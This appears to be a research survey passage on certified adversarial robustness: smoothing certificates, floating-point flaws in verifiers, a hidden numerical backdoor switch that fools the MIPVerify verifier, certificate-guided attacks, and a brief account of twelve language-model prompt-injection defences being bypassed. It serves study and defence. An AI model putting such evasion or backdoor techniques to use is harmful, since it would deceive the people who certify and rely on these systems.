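Certified radii are small. An attacker who spreads an l₂ radius of 0.5 evenly across a 224-by-224 colour image can change each value by only a third of one step on the 255-step scale. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at an l∞ radius of 8/255 is 40.39%, while the most robust model in Bunzel's data kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. These figures describe different models, so the gap shows how much accuracy researchers give up for a proof at that radius, not how many adversarial examples AutoAttack missed.

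Lin and his co-authors report 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at an l₂ radius of 0.5, far above the 61.4% in the table. To save time, they replace the network with a linear approximation and sample from a simple probability distribution fitted to it. Their lower bound accounts for sampling error, but neither it nor their radius formula accounts for the difference between the approximation and the network. They prove that this difference is small when the noise barely changes the network's scores. The table omits the result because it isn't a guarantee about the network itself. Their comparison also gives 78.4% for UCAN, which uses uneven noise. Such noise protects a stretched region instead of a ball, so a single radius doesn't describe that region well.

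### Mathematical, implementation and security claims

People who call a model "certified robust" may be making any of three claims, and different evidence would refute each.

The mathematical claim is that an idealised model's output is constant over the perturbation set. For the neuron above, the claim is that 2a − b is positive for every a from 0.5 to 0.7 and every b from 0.2 to 0.4. Only a counterexample in exact arithmetic could refute this, though a gap in the proof would remove the reason to believe it. Attackers' behaviour doesn't affect whether it is true. Sun and his co-authors wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This makes a gap very unlikely, but people still have to judge whether the checked theorem is the one they need.

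The implementation claim is that the program, as it runs on real hardware, has the property the theorem describes. An altered picture inside the set refutes this claim if the running program labels it differently. The theorem can still be true, because the program may have rounded numbers in ways the proof ignored. Hu and his co-authors, for example, need weight matrices that preserve distances exactly. To save time, they update these matrices with an approximate formula. Its small errors would build up, so they correct the matrices after every pass through the training data. The final K equals 1 only to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

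In randomized smoothing, even a perfect computer couldn't run the certified model g, because g is defined by probabilities over all possible noise. The deployed program instead classifies a limited number of noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, and a close vote may come out differently on another run. An attack on the deployed system may therefore succeed because of an unlucky vote, even though g's answer hasn't changed.

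Researchers can test the implementation claim by attacking a certified model inside its perturbation set, where its accuracy should never fall below its certified accuracy. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes such a check on software that detects network intrusions. The system's resistance to attack stayed well above its certified accuracy in all four comparisons. The test was mild because the attacks targeted a different model, which made them less likely to expose a fault. The attacks also used the l∞ distance, while the certificates used l₂.

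The security claim is that the certified system will resist real attackers. It follows from the other two claims only if attackers stay inside the perturbation set and the system's original answers are right. One successful attack can refute it, even one the certificate never covered. Cullen and colleagues give the example of rotating or shifting a picture, which the usual norm balls are unlikely to cover. If a rotated picture gets past a certified filter, the filter has failed as a defence, even if the proof is sound and the program implements it correctly.

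When an attack succeeds with an input inside the perturbation set, an investigator can narrow down the fault by repeating the calculation with greater precision. If the original label then returns, the fault was probably in the program's arithmetic. If it doesn't, the investigator has to check the proof and the rest of the program. With a smoothed model, the certificate may also be one of the few that the method allows to be false.

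### Counting false certificates

A smoothing certificate depends on a random sample, and an unlucky sample can make the top label look more common than it is. When α is 0.001, this happens for at most one input in 1,000 on average. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so researchers who certify them all should expect up to 10 false certificates even if the theorem is true and the code has no bugs. The real number may be lower, because the formula allows for the worst possible f and a radius based on an overestimated probability may still be safe for the actual f.

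A single counterexample therefore shows that one certificate is false, but it would take many to refute the method. If the samples are independent and the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 pictures is at most 10, the chance of getting 30 or more is below one in a million, so 30 confirmed counterexamples would be strong evidence of a mistake in the proof or the program. But a single confirmed counterexample to an interval or Lipschitz certificate shows that something is wrong, because those methods allow for no failures.

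Confirming a counterexample to a smoothing certificate also takes sampling. To show that g gives the altered picture a different label, a critic has to take another vote over noisy copies, and that vote could also be wrong. The critic can make this risk as small as necessary by using more copies.

The 0.001 applies to each input separately. Among 1,000 certified pictures, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%. Someone who wants 99.9% confidence in all 10,000 certificates at once can set α to 0.001/10,000, or one in ten million, for each. This works because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate error probabilities. Sun and colleagues use the same rule to divide α between two smoothed models, one of which sets the noise level for the other. With σ at 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the stricter setting lowers the largest possible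 radius only slightly, from about 1.60 to 1.47.

These figures measure how often the sampling goes wrong, not the probability that an attack will succeed. They don't cover attackers who go beyond the radius.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate shows that a label won't change within the radius, but the label may already be wrong. Cullen et al. (2025) state this as a theorem. A certificate of any size may belong to a correct or incorrect label, so its existence doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input.

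Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives everything the same label, with a fixed probability of 0.75. If σ is 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a radius of 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.34. All these certificates are true, since the label never changes. But in a test with ten equally common classes, the classifier is wrong 90% of the time.

Certified accuracy hides this problem because it counts only pictures the model labels correctly, and researchers know the correct labels in advance. A deployed system has neither the correct label nor the original picture, so it draws its ball around whatever it receives. If an attacker has already moved a picture well into the region where the model gives a wrong label, the ball lies in that region too. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Et Tu Certifications* that adversarial examples can also have certificates.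 They expect an attacker to want one, because an input with a radius of zero would probably attract attention.

Certificates still provide some information about attacks despite the theorem. If the original picture has a certified radius r, the altered one has a radius r′, and their labels differ, the two balls can't overlap, because a picture in both would need two labels. The attacker must therefore have moved the picture by at least r + r′. If a system certifies the picture it receives at a radius of 0.64 and attackers can't move pictures by more than 0.5, the original lies inside the ball around the received picture and has the same label. The picture may still have been altered, and its label may still be wrong, but the alteration didn't change the label. Cullen et al. accept that the guarantee holds against attackers who stay within the certified bound. Without an assumed limit on how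 far attackers can move a picture, the certificate can't rule out that an attack changed the label.

They also consider whether a small radius might be a warning sign, since adversarial examples tend to lie close to the boundary between two labels. They regard this as a rule of thumb with no theory behind it, and argue that a deployed system can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. This argument is more convincing for smoothing, where an abstention means that the vote was too close for the sample size. With interval methods, a certificate may be missing because the ranges were too wide or the verifier ran out of time, as happened with the first network that Melis and co-authors tested.

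## Refuting a robustness claim on its own terms

The cleanest way to refute a robustness claim is to accept its threat model in full and find an adversarial example within it. The defender then can't object that the attack fell outside the threat model. Researchers first did this to defences without proofs, and later to certificates and the programs that issue them.

### Defences without certificates

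In 2018, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers on uncertified defences that were claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked all nine defences, using the distances specified in the original papers. Their attacker knew the network and the defence, but not any random choices the defence would make. Seven of the nine defences relied on depriving attackers of a useful gradient. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

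Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven methods that hid the gradient, and to 5% and 9% for two others. The last kept 55% on handwritten digits, because an attack that should have defeated it in theory worked imperfectly in practice. Adversarial training, one of the two methods that didn't hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 0.031, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

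The gradient was missing for several reasons. Some defences passed the image through a step that has no usable derivative, some made random changes to it, and others ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The attackers could still estimate a useful gradient by other means. Athalye and colleagues point out that violating the threat model would often have been easier. By keeping to it, they showed that the original claims were false and the tests behind them inadequate.

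In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and others circumvented thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The developers had tried to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but the attacks were too weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and others got past twelve defences meant to protect language models from malicious prompts, most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of the twelve had originally reported near-zero success rates for attackers.

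### How much a failed attack proves

Each of these defences had survived some attack before it was published. How much that should count as evidence of robustness depends on how likely the attack was to find an adversarial example if one existed.

Suppose an attack finds existing adversarial examples only 5% of the time. Someone who thinks a picture is 50% likely to be robust should raise that probability to only about 51% when the attack fails. If the attack finds them 95% of the time, its failure should raise the probability to about 95%. Repeating the weak attack on thousands of pictures doesn't help much if the same defect, such as a missing gradient, blocks it every time. Mayo's idea of severe testing leads to the same conclusion.

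Nobody knows an attack's true detection rate, but a tester can look for signs that it is low. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, so if an unlimited attack succeeds less than 100% of the time, the attack is at fault. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs:

- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
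- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- Allowing much larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

Adversarial training had been evaluated with all of these checks, so its results were better evidence than most. But the checks can show only that an attack is too weak, not that it is strong enough.

### How rounding separates a network from its proof

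A certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. But it usually describes a network that calculates with real numbers of unlimited precision, and no computer runs such a network.

Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. A computer working from left to right gets 0, because 10²⁰ + 2020 is rounded to 10²⁰. If it calculates 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 instead, it gets the correct answer, 2020. The order of the additions can therefore change the result, which doesn't happen in ordinary algebra.

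The same effect can separate a deployed network from the one in the proof:

1. A verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of networks, calculates that the correct label's score beats every other score by at least some margin across the whole perturbation set. Suppose the margin is 0.0000001.
2. The deployed network calculates each score by adding up many products, and rounds as it goes.
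3. The order of the additions depends on the software and the chip, so two machines with identical weights can get slightly different scores.
4. If these errors exceed the margin, the deployed network may change its label for an image inside the set, although the real-number network never would.

The verifier also rounds, so it may overestimate the margin. The measured distance between two images contains rounding errors too, so an image that appears to be just inside the set may be just outside it.

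### Certified pictures and a hidden switch

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such images using MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which should either prove a property or find a counterexample given enough time. They trained one network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR-10, and took 32 certified test pictures from each dataset. They darkened each picture until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched the perturbation set for an image that the running program labelled differently.

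They repeated the search for five standard ways of computing a convolution, the main operation in these networks, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. On CIFAR-10 they succeeded for 6 of the 32 pictures with one method and for 25 with another, a fast method with larger rounding errors. The weights were the same each time, so whether a certificate was true depended on how the convolutions were computed.

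Jia and Rinard chose the darkened pictures because their margins were close to zero, so 82 in 320 doesn't estimate how often ordinary certificates are false. CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but none of the darkened ones. Looser bounds make a verifier certify fewer pictures, but they also leave slack that can absorb rounding errors. Jia and Rinard did get a false certificate from CROWN, but only with a network they had designed to produce one.

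An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. Zombori and colleagues imagine someone submitting a network to an authority that certifies AI systems. They built a small network with a switch that depends on a sum like the one above. The deployed network adds the numbers in an order that gives the right answer, but the verifier's solver loses the small number and wrongly rules out the switch turning on. MIPVerify missed the switch at every setting they tried, with each of three solvers.

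They then built the switch into an MNIST classifier as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Slightly brightening the top left pixel moved every label up by one, so that a 3 became a 4. At an l∞ radius of 0.1, the backdoored classifier's adversarial error was 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure it gave for the classifier without the backdoor.

Some verifiers avoid the solver's mistake by rounding every bound outwards, but they still bound the output of the full-precision network rather than that of the deployed one. In 2025 researchers built networks that exploit this difference by classifying normally in theory and in some computing environments but swapping their labels in another. The researchers proved that such networks mislead every sound verifier that they knew of.

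### Rounding errors in certified radii

Jia and Rinard had to alter their starting pictures. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, started from unaltered test pictures and looked for adversarial examples just inside the certified l₂ radius. They began with linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the nearest change of label:

R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

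Here w holds the classifier's weights, x is the input and b is a constant. An attack within R should never succeed, but if the computer rounds R up, an attack just outside the true radius can succeed while still falling within the rounded one. On randomly generated classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the success rate levelled off at around 50%, probably because the computer rounds the radius up about half the time.

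These attacks counted as successes if the measured distance was within the radius, even though that measurement was rounded. When Jin and his co-authors required a guaranteed upper bound on the distance to be within the radius, the success rate fell to around 5%. For linear classifiers trained on MNIST, the highest rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from rounding errors in the measured distance, but the stricter test still found false certificates.

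For neural networks, they used only the looser test. The β-CROWN verifier wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 pictures for which they had found an adversarial example. For an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons, a solver-based verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671, or 15.83%.

Jin and colleagues also report success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing, with α, the method's permitted failure rate, set at 0.001. The 21.11% figure probably reflects sampling error more than rounding error. It comes from votes over only 100 noisy copies, and the rate at the same noise level was 4.79% with 10,000 copies. Taking more samples would not in itself reduce rounding errors. The attack also tried 1,000 altered versions of each picture and counted a success if any of them changed the label. If 60% of all possible noisy copies favour the right label, a vote over 100 copies still goes wrong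 about 1.6% of the time, so 1,000 fresh votes would almost certainly produce at least one error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to α.

Voráček and Hein (2022) provide clearer evidence in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. They constructed an example in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 despite an adversarial example at distance 0.8, and used the same weakness to produce false certificates for CIFAR-10. The theorem behind smoothing relies on the noisy copies of neighbouring pictures overlapping. On a computer, however, adding noise to a number can give only a limited set of results, which depends on the number. A classifier could therefore tell apart copies that should overlap according to the theorem.

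### Repairs

Jia and Rinard reject the simplest repair, as does Jin's team. That repair is to claim a slightly smaller radius than the verifier reports, for example 0.09999 when it has certified 0.1. They reject it because nobody knows in advance how large the error can be. Jin's team says it is easy to construct a linear classifier that an attacker can fool even after the defender subtracts 0.1 from the radius.

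Their repair tracks rounding errors by replacing every number with an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, and reporting the lower end of the resulting radius. This reduced the attack's success rate against the random linear classifiers to zero under both ways of measuring distance. Voráček and Hein developed a sound version of smoothing that runs essentially as fast as the unsound one when pixel values come in fixed steps. For the image classifiers they tested, the two versions gave very similar certificates, so the flaw seems to have had little effect on ordinary models.

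A complete verifier is harder to repair. Jia and Rinard consider a solver that uses exact fractions, but they expect it to be too slow, and its answers would apply only to a network that also calculates exactly. A solver that always rounds in the safe direction is more practical, but its results hold only for particular ways of running the network, so Jia and Rinard ask developers to state which ones.

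They also suggest restricting networks to multiples of a fixed step. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and rounding errors never exceed 0.001, rounding to the nearest 0.01 recovers the exact answer on any machine. However, researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

Zombori and colleagues propose defending against their own backdoor by adding tiny random changes to the weights before verification. Changes of about one part in a billion left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11% but disrupted the exact cancellation on which the switch depends. In about half of the altered networks, the switch stayed off permanently. When it still worked, the verifier detected the backdoor for 98.3% of the test pictures. They expect that other numerical attacks would get around this defence.

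### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers can also contain programming errors, which are hard to notice because a false proof looks like a real one. If one verifier reports that a property holds and no other can prove or refute it, nobody has an independent result to check it against.

In 2021, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, didn't require tools to produce a counterexample when they claimed that a property was false. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes settling disagreements between tools either by a vote or by rejecting an answer that differed from all the others. The organisers acknowledged that such an answer could have been correct.

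By 2023 a tool had to supply a counterexample, and it lost 150 points for each wrong answer. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that one tool received 41 penalties on a single set of problems and scored −6,150, while the best tool proved 63 of the properties. But a tool was penalised only if someone found a counterexample. That year the verifier Marabou reported every property as proved in a set of problems about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and no competitor could refute any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an external solver.

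Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), who recount this episode in *SoundnessBench*, created test problems with known answers. They trained networks to give a wrong label at chosen points inside the perturbation set and correct labels wherever else an attack was likely to look. They then discarded any problem whose counterexample a stronger attack could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that certifies robustness on any of these problems must contain a mistake. The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

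Zhou and his co-authors mixed in ordinary problems so that developers couldn't assume that every property was false. A version of their benchmark in the 2025 competition lacked this safeguard. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every problem in that version has a counterexample. A developer who knew this could prevent a tool from claiming any proofs there, which would hide a bug without fixing it.

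Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out the current scoring in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and an unsolved problem scores zero. If the organisers caught every error, guessing would raise a tool's expected score only if it was right more than 93.75% of the time. When tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample must produce it. If it can't, the organisers accept the claimed proof.

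The 2026 rules also deal with rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for "refuting" it. A counterexample's input must now meet the limits exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Fixing the software makes the verdict reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues concede that very close cases may still come out differently on another system.

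### Measuring a proved privacy bound

Differential privacy, another field built on proofs, provides a well-documented case of a measurement that contradicted a guarantee. An algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. Two parameters, ε and δ, limit the change. (This ε is not a radius.) They also limit how well anyone can guess whether a particular record was in the training data:

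(TPR − δ) / FPR < e^ε

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the guesser says "yes" when the record was there, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often they say "yes" when it wasn't.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) tested Backpropagation Clipping, a training method whose developers claimed an ε of 0.21 and a δ of 0.00001. Under that guarantee, a rule for guessing which models were trained with a particular picture can flag those models at most about 1.23 times as often as models trained without it. Tramèr and his co-authors trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled picture. Their rule flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the picture and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of about 28. Even after a generous allowance for chance, the ratio was above 16, which requires an ε of more than 2.79. The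 probability of such a result under the claimed guarantee was below one in ten billion.

They chose the picture and the guessing rule using separate models, which they then discarded, so the main result isn't the luckiest of many attempts. A thousand models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. If the test had not rejected the claim, that would not have confirmed the guarantee, which covers every possible record and not just that one picture.

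The cause was a programming error. The method limits each picture's influence on training and adds noise in proportion to that limit. Training also averages over batches of 4,096 pictures. The code calculated the noise as if the limit applied before the division by 4,096, but it applied afterwards. One picture could therefore have 4,096 times the influence the calculation allowed for, and the noise was too small by the same factor. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match their theory.

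Such errors are common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that affect the libraries' guarantees. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers both times. If a step that shouldn't depend on the data gives different results, the tool has found a leak. The tool also measures one record's influence and compares it with the influence declared in the program. Unlike the test by Tramèr and colleagues, which treated the program as a black box, this tool points to the faulty step.

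Sometimes the proof itself is flawed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, cite a prize-winning 2022 paper that claimed training on a condensed version of a dataset protects privacy. Critics found that the proof assumed something stronger than what it concluded. The proof therefore gives no support to the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Schaeffer and his co-authors complain that machine-learning conferences have no official way to attach such a correction to a published paper.

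### Which claims failed

| Case | Source of the failure | Claim refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Defences that hide the gradient (Athalye and colleagues) | Attacks used in the original tests were too weak | Security claim, within the stated threat model |
| Darkened pictures (Jia and Rinard) | Rounding that the verifier did not model | Implementation claim |
| Network with a hidden switch (Zombori and colleagues) | Rounding in the verifier | Mathematical claim about that network |
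| Linear classifiers (Jin and colleagues) | Program reported a slightly larger radius than the formula gives | Implementation claim |
| Randomized smoothing (Voráček and Hein) | Noise added in floating-point arithmetic | Implementation claim |
| Planted counterexamples (Zhou and colleagues) | Bugs in verifiers | Mathematical claims about those networks |
| Backpropagation Clipping (Tramèr and colleagues) | Noise too small by a factor of 4,096 | Implementation claim |

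No measurement in the table refuted a general theorem, such as the one behind randomized smoothing. The mathematical claims that failed were verdicts about particular networks, which a verifier had reported as proved after a calculation error. Even in exact real arithmetic, these networks change their label inside the perturbation set, so running them at higher precision would not restore the original label.

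A false certificate also undermines any security claim that depends on it, but some false certificates help an attacker more than others. The gaps that Jin's team found in linear classifiers were often around the fifteenth decimal place, and an attacker who can get that close to the certified radius can usually go just beyond it, where the certificate does not apply. The hidden switch is far more serious because it lets whoever built the network change the label of any picture while the verifier reports nothing unusual.

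## Attacks that succeed while the certificate stays valid

An attack can succeed while the certificate stays valid, because every certificate covers a limited set of changes. An attacker can instead make changes that the chosen distance measures badly. Some attacks also use the certificate itself.

### Converting a radius from one distance to another

A certificate may be stated in one distance while the attacker's limit is stated in another. This is the case in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, which warns readers not to treat its l₂ certificates as full l∞ certificates.

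Simple geometry gives the conversion. Suppose an attacker changes each of d values by at most ε. The squares of the changes add up to at most dε², so the l₂ distance is at most ε√d. All such changes stay inside an l₂ ball of radius R as long as

ε ≤ R / √d

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an l₂ radius of 0.5 guarantees an l∞ radius of only 0.5/√3072, which is about 0.009, or 2.3/255. Changing every value by slightly more than this takes the picture out of the l₂ ball. The usual l∞ benchmark is 8/255.

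Converting in the other direction is just as costly. An l∞ certificate of radius ε guarantees an l₂ radius of only ε, because an attacker could spend the whole l₂ distance on a single value. A certificate at 8/255 thus guarantees an l₂ radius of 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual 0.5. Cullen and colleagues state the general rule in their 2025 paper. A certificate of radius r_p in the l_p distance rules out l_q attacks only up to

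r_q = min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r_p

With p = 2 and q = ∞, 1/q is zero and the rule reduces to R/√d.

An attacker can change some values by more than 2.3/255 and still stay within the certificate's l₂ radius of 0.5, for example by changing 254 of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255 and leaving the rest alone. But covering the whole l∞ ball of radius 8/255 takes an l₂ radius of 1.74, and randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies can't certify more than about 1.6, so no certificate from that set-up can rule out every attack that the l∞ benchmark allows.

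The conversion also makes some published results easier to compare. The best smoothing method certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an l₂ radius of 0.5, so it certified at least 61.4% at an l∞ radius of 2.3/255. That is close to the 65.08% that Melis and co-authors certified directly at 2/255.

### Large changes that are hard to see

Some changes that people barely notice are large under either distance. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by 5 levels, about 2% of the range, moves it by an l₂ distance of 1.09, more than twice the usual radius. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel replaces each value with its neighbour's. If neighbouring values typically differ by 10 levels, the shift moves the picture by about 2.2. Other researchers have fooled classifiers with small rotations and shifts, or by changing a picture's colours but not its brightness.

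Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, set out to obtain a strong certificate as well as a wrong label. Their Shadow Attack has no limit on distance. It looks for a change δ that makes the following as large as possible:

−L(x + δ, wrong label) − λ_c · C(δ) − λ_tv · TV(δ) − λ_s · Dissim(δ)

The first term rewards changes that push the classifier firmly towards the wrong label. The other three are penalties. C grows with the average change in each colour, TV with abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and Dissim with differences between the changes to red, green and blue. The λs set the weight of each penalty. The resulting change is a smooth lightening or darkening, much like a soft shadow.

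Ghiasi and co-authors attacked randomized smoothing by averaging L over 400 noisy copies of the picture, since a wrong label gets a large certified radius only if nearly all noisy copies receive it. On CIFAR-10 they tried every wrong label and kept the best result. When red, green and blue could change separately, the attack found an adversarial example for every picture on which the classifier hadn't abstained. It succeeded for 98.5% of them when all three had to change together.

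The table gives the average certified radii of the original and altered pictures.

| Pictures | Noise (σ) | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

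On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had larger radii than the genuine ones at every noise level. A defender who treated a small radius as a sign of tampering would probably have rejected more genuine pictures than altered ones. On ImageNet with more noise, the altered pictures had clearly smaller radii, so the same rule would have helped somewhat. However, Ghiasi's team tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet picture to save time, and a fuller search might have found larger radii.

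They also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones. At an l∞ radius of 8/255, the larger networks certified the correct label for an average of 28.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and a *wrong* label for 32.7% of attacked ones. At 2/255 the figures were 46.1% and 50.2% according to the paper's results table, although its text gives the second as roughly 15%. Attacks that aimed only for a wrong label produced weaker certificates, so the attacker has to target the certificate too.

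These certificates are "technically correct", as Ghiasi and colleagues put it, because the label is constant around the altered picture. Certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so the attack on CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.5 must have moved pictures by an average of at least about 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. Spread evenly, that changes each colour value by about five levels on the 0–255 scale. An attacker who had to stay within 0.5 could not have done this, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within 0.5 if a distance of 1.12 looks like a change in the lighting. The only evidence that people would overlook these changes is a set of example pictures, which were not tested on viewers.

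### Small changes that people do see

A ball can also be too large. If it contains a picture that people would label differently from the original, a certificate guarantees that the model will misclassify that picture.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such pictures among MNIST's handwritten digits. Researchers had certified MNIST models at an l∞ radius of up to 0.4 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. At that radius, an attacker can darken a white pixel from 1 to 0.6 and lighten a black one from 0 to 0.4. These changes remove most of the contrast between pen stroke and background, and a faint new stroke can look almost as strong as the faded original.

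For each picture of a digit, the automated attack searched the training data for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then made the first picture as close to the second as the limit allowed. The team produced 100 such pictures for each of several limits. One researcher also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

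Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered picture counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new digit. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The automated attack succeeded for 21% of pictures at a radius of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while the handmade pictures succeeded 26% and 88% of the time at the same radii. A separate attack, which limited the number of pixels changed rather than the size of each change, succeeded for 55 of 100 pictures, typically by altering about 25 of the 784 pixels. In a forerunner of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the corresponding figure was 48 of 100.

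Tramèr and his co-authors then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated pictures, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as a robust model should, but it agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the handmade pictures it agreed with them on 12%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof was correct, and the model erred because it kept the original label, as the proof guaranteed.

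Training for robustness made this failure more common. On pictures that people relabeled at a perturbation radius of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a model designed to withstand attacks, agreed 8% of the time. Adversarially trained models also did worse when trained with a larger radius.

A smaller radius reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the nearest picture that people would label differently is at distance ε* from the original. A model that is robust beyond ε* will get that picture wrong, while one that is robust only up to ε* may still be fooled by a meaningless change slightly further out. No radius avoids both failures unless the distance measure always puts pictures that people label alike closer together than pictures they label differently. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as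 the original classification task, since anyone who had one could classify every picture perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

How much this matters outside MNIST depends on the radius. One of their ImageNet examples replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple at an l₂ distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. According to Ghiasi and colleagues, a smoothing certificate has a radius of at most about 4σ, even when all the noisy copies get the same label. At σ = 1, the highest noise level they tested, the radius is therefore at most about 4, far too small to include the pineapple. On CIFAR-10, however, the standard l∞ ball of 8/255 is large enough for the problem to arise.

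Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained an uncertified classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius. They showed three people and the language model GPT-4 the 2,629 altered test pictures that the classifier got wrong. The people labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. A picture counted as valid if two of the four labellers recognised the original class or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 were invalid, and in 39% of those the attack had turned one object into another, so that the classifier and most of the people made the same wrong choice.

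There are about 280 of those pictures in a test set of 10,000. If the labellers' judgement is right, then in nearly 3% of the balls, a model with perfect certified accuracy at 8/255 would have to give at least one picture an answer that people reject. Certified accuracy at this radius is still far below the resulting ceiling of about 97%, so the ceiling isn't what holds certification back today, but it does make 100% the wrong target. The estimate is rough because all three labellers belonged to the research team. Bartoldson and colleagues have put some of the pictures in a public quiz so that others can check it.

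The same problem arises with text, where changing enough words changes the meaning. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies detectors of harmful prompts against a limited number of altered words or tokens. Alongside the certified radius, it reports an estimated "Human Bound" to mark where the meaning would change. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies pictures that an attacker has altered heavily without changing the label the model gives them. It reports that whether training against small changes helps with these pictures is an open question.

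### Certificates as a guide for attackers

A certificate tells a defender where no adversarial example exists, and an attacker can use the same information to avoid searching there. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues built an attack on this idea. It has two stages:

1. The attacker reads the certified radius at the current picture and steps just beyond it, in the direction that most reduces the gap between the two leading labels. The next certificate rules out another ball, and the attacker repeats the step until the label changes.
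2. The altered picture now has a certificate of its own, for the wrong label. Every picture in its ball is therefore also an adversarial example, so the attacker can move almost a full radius back towards the original without losing the wrong label. Repeating this makes the change smaller and smaller.

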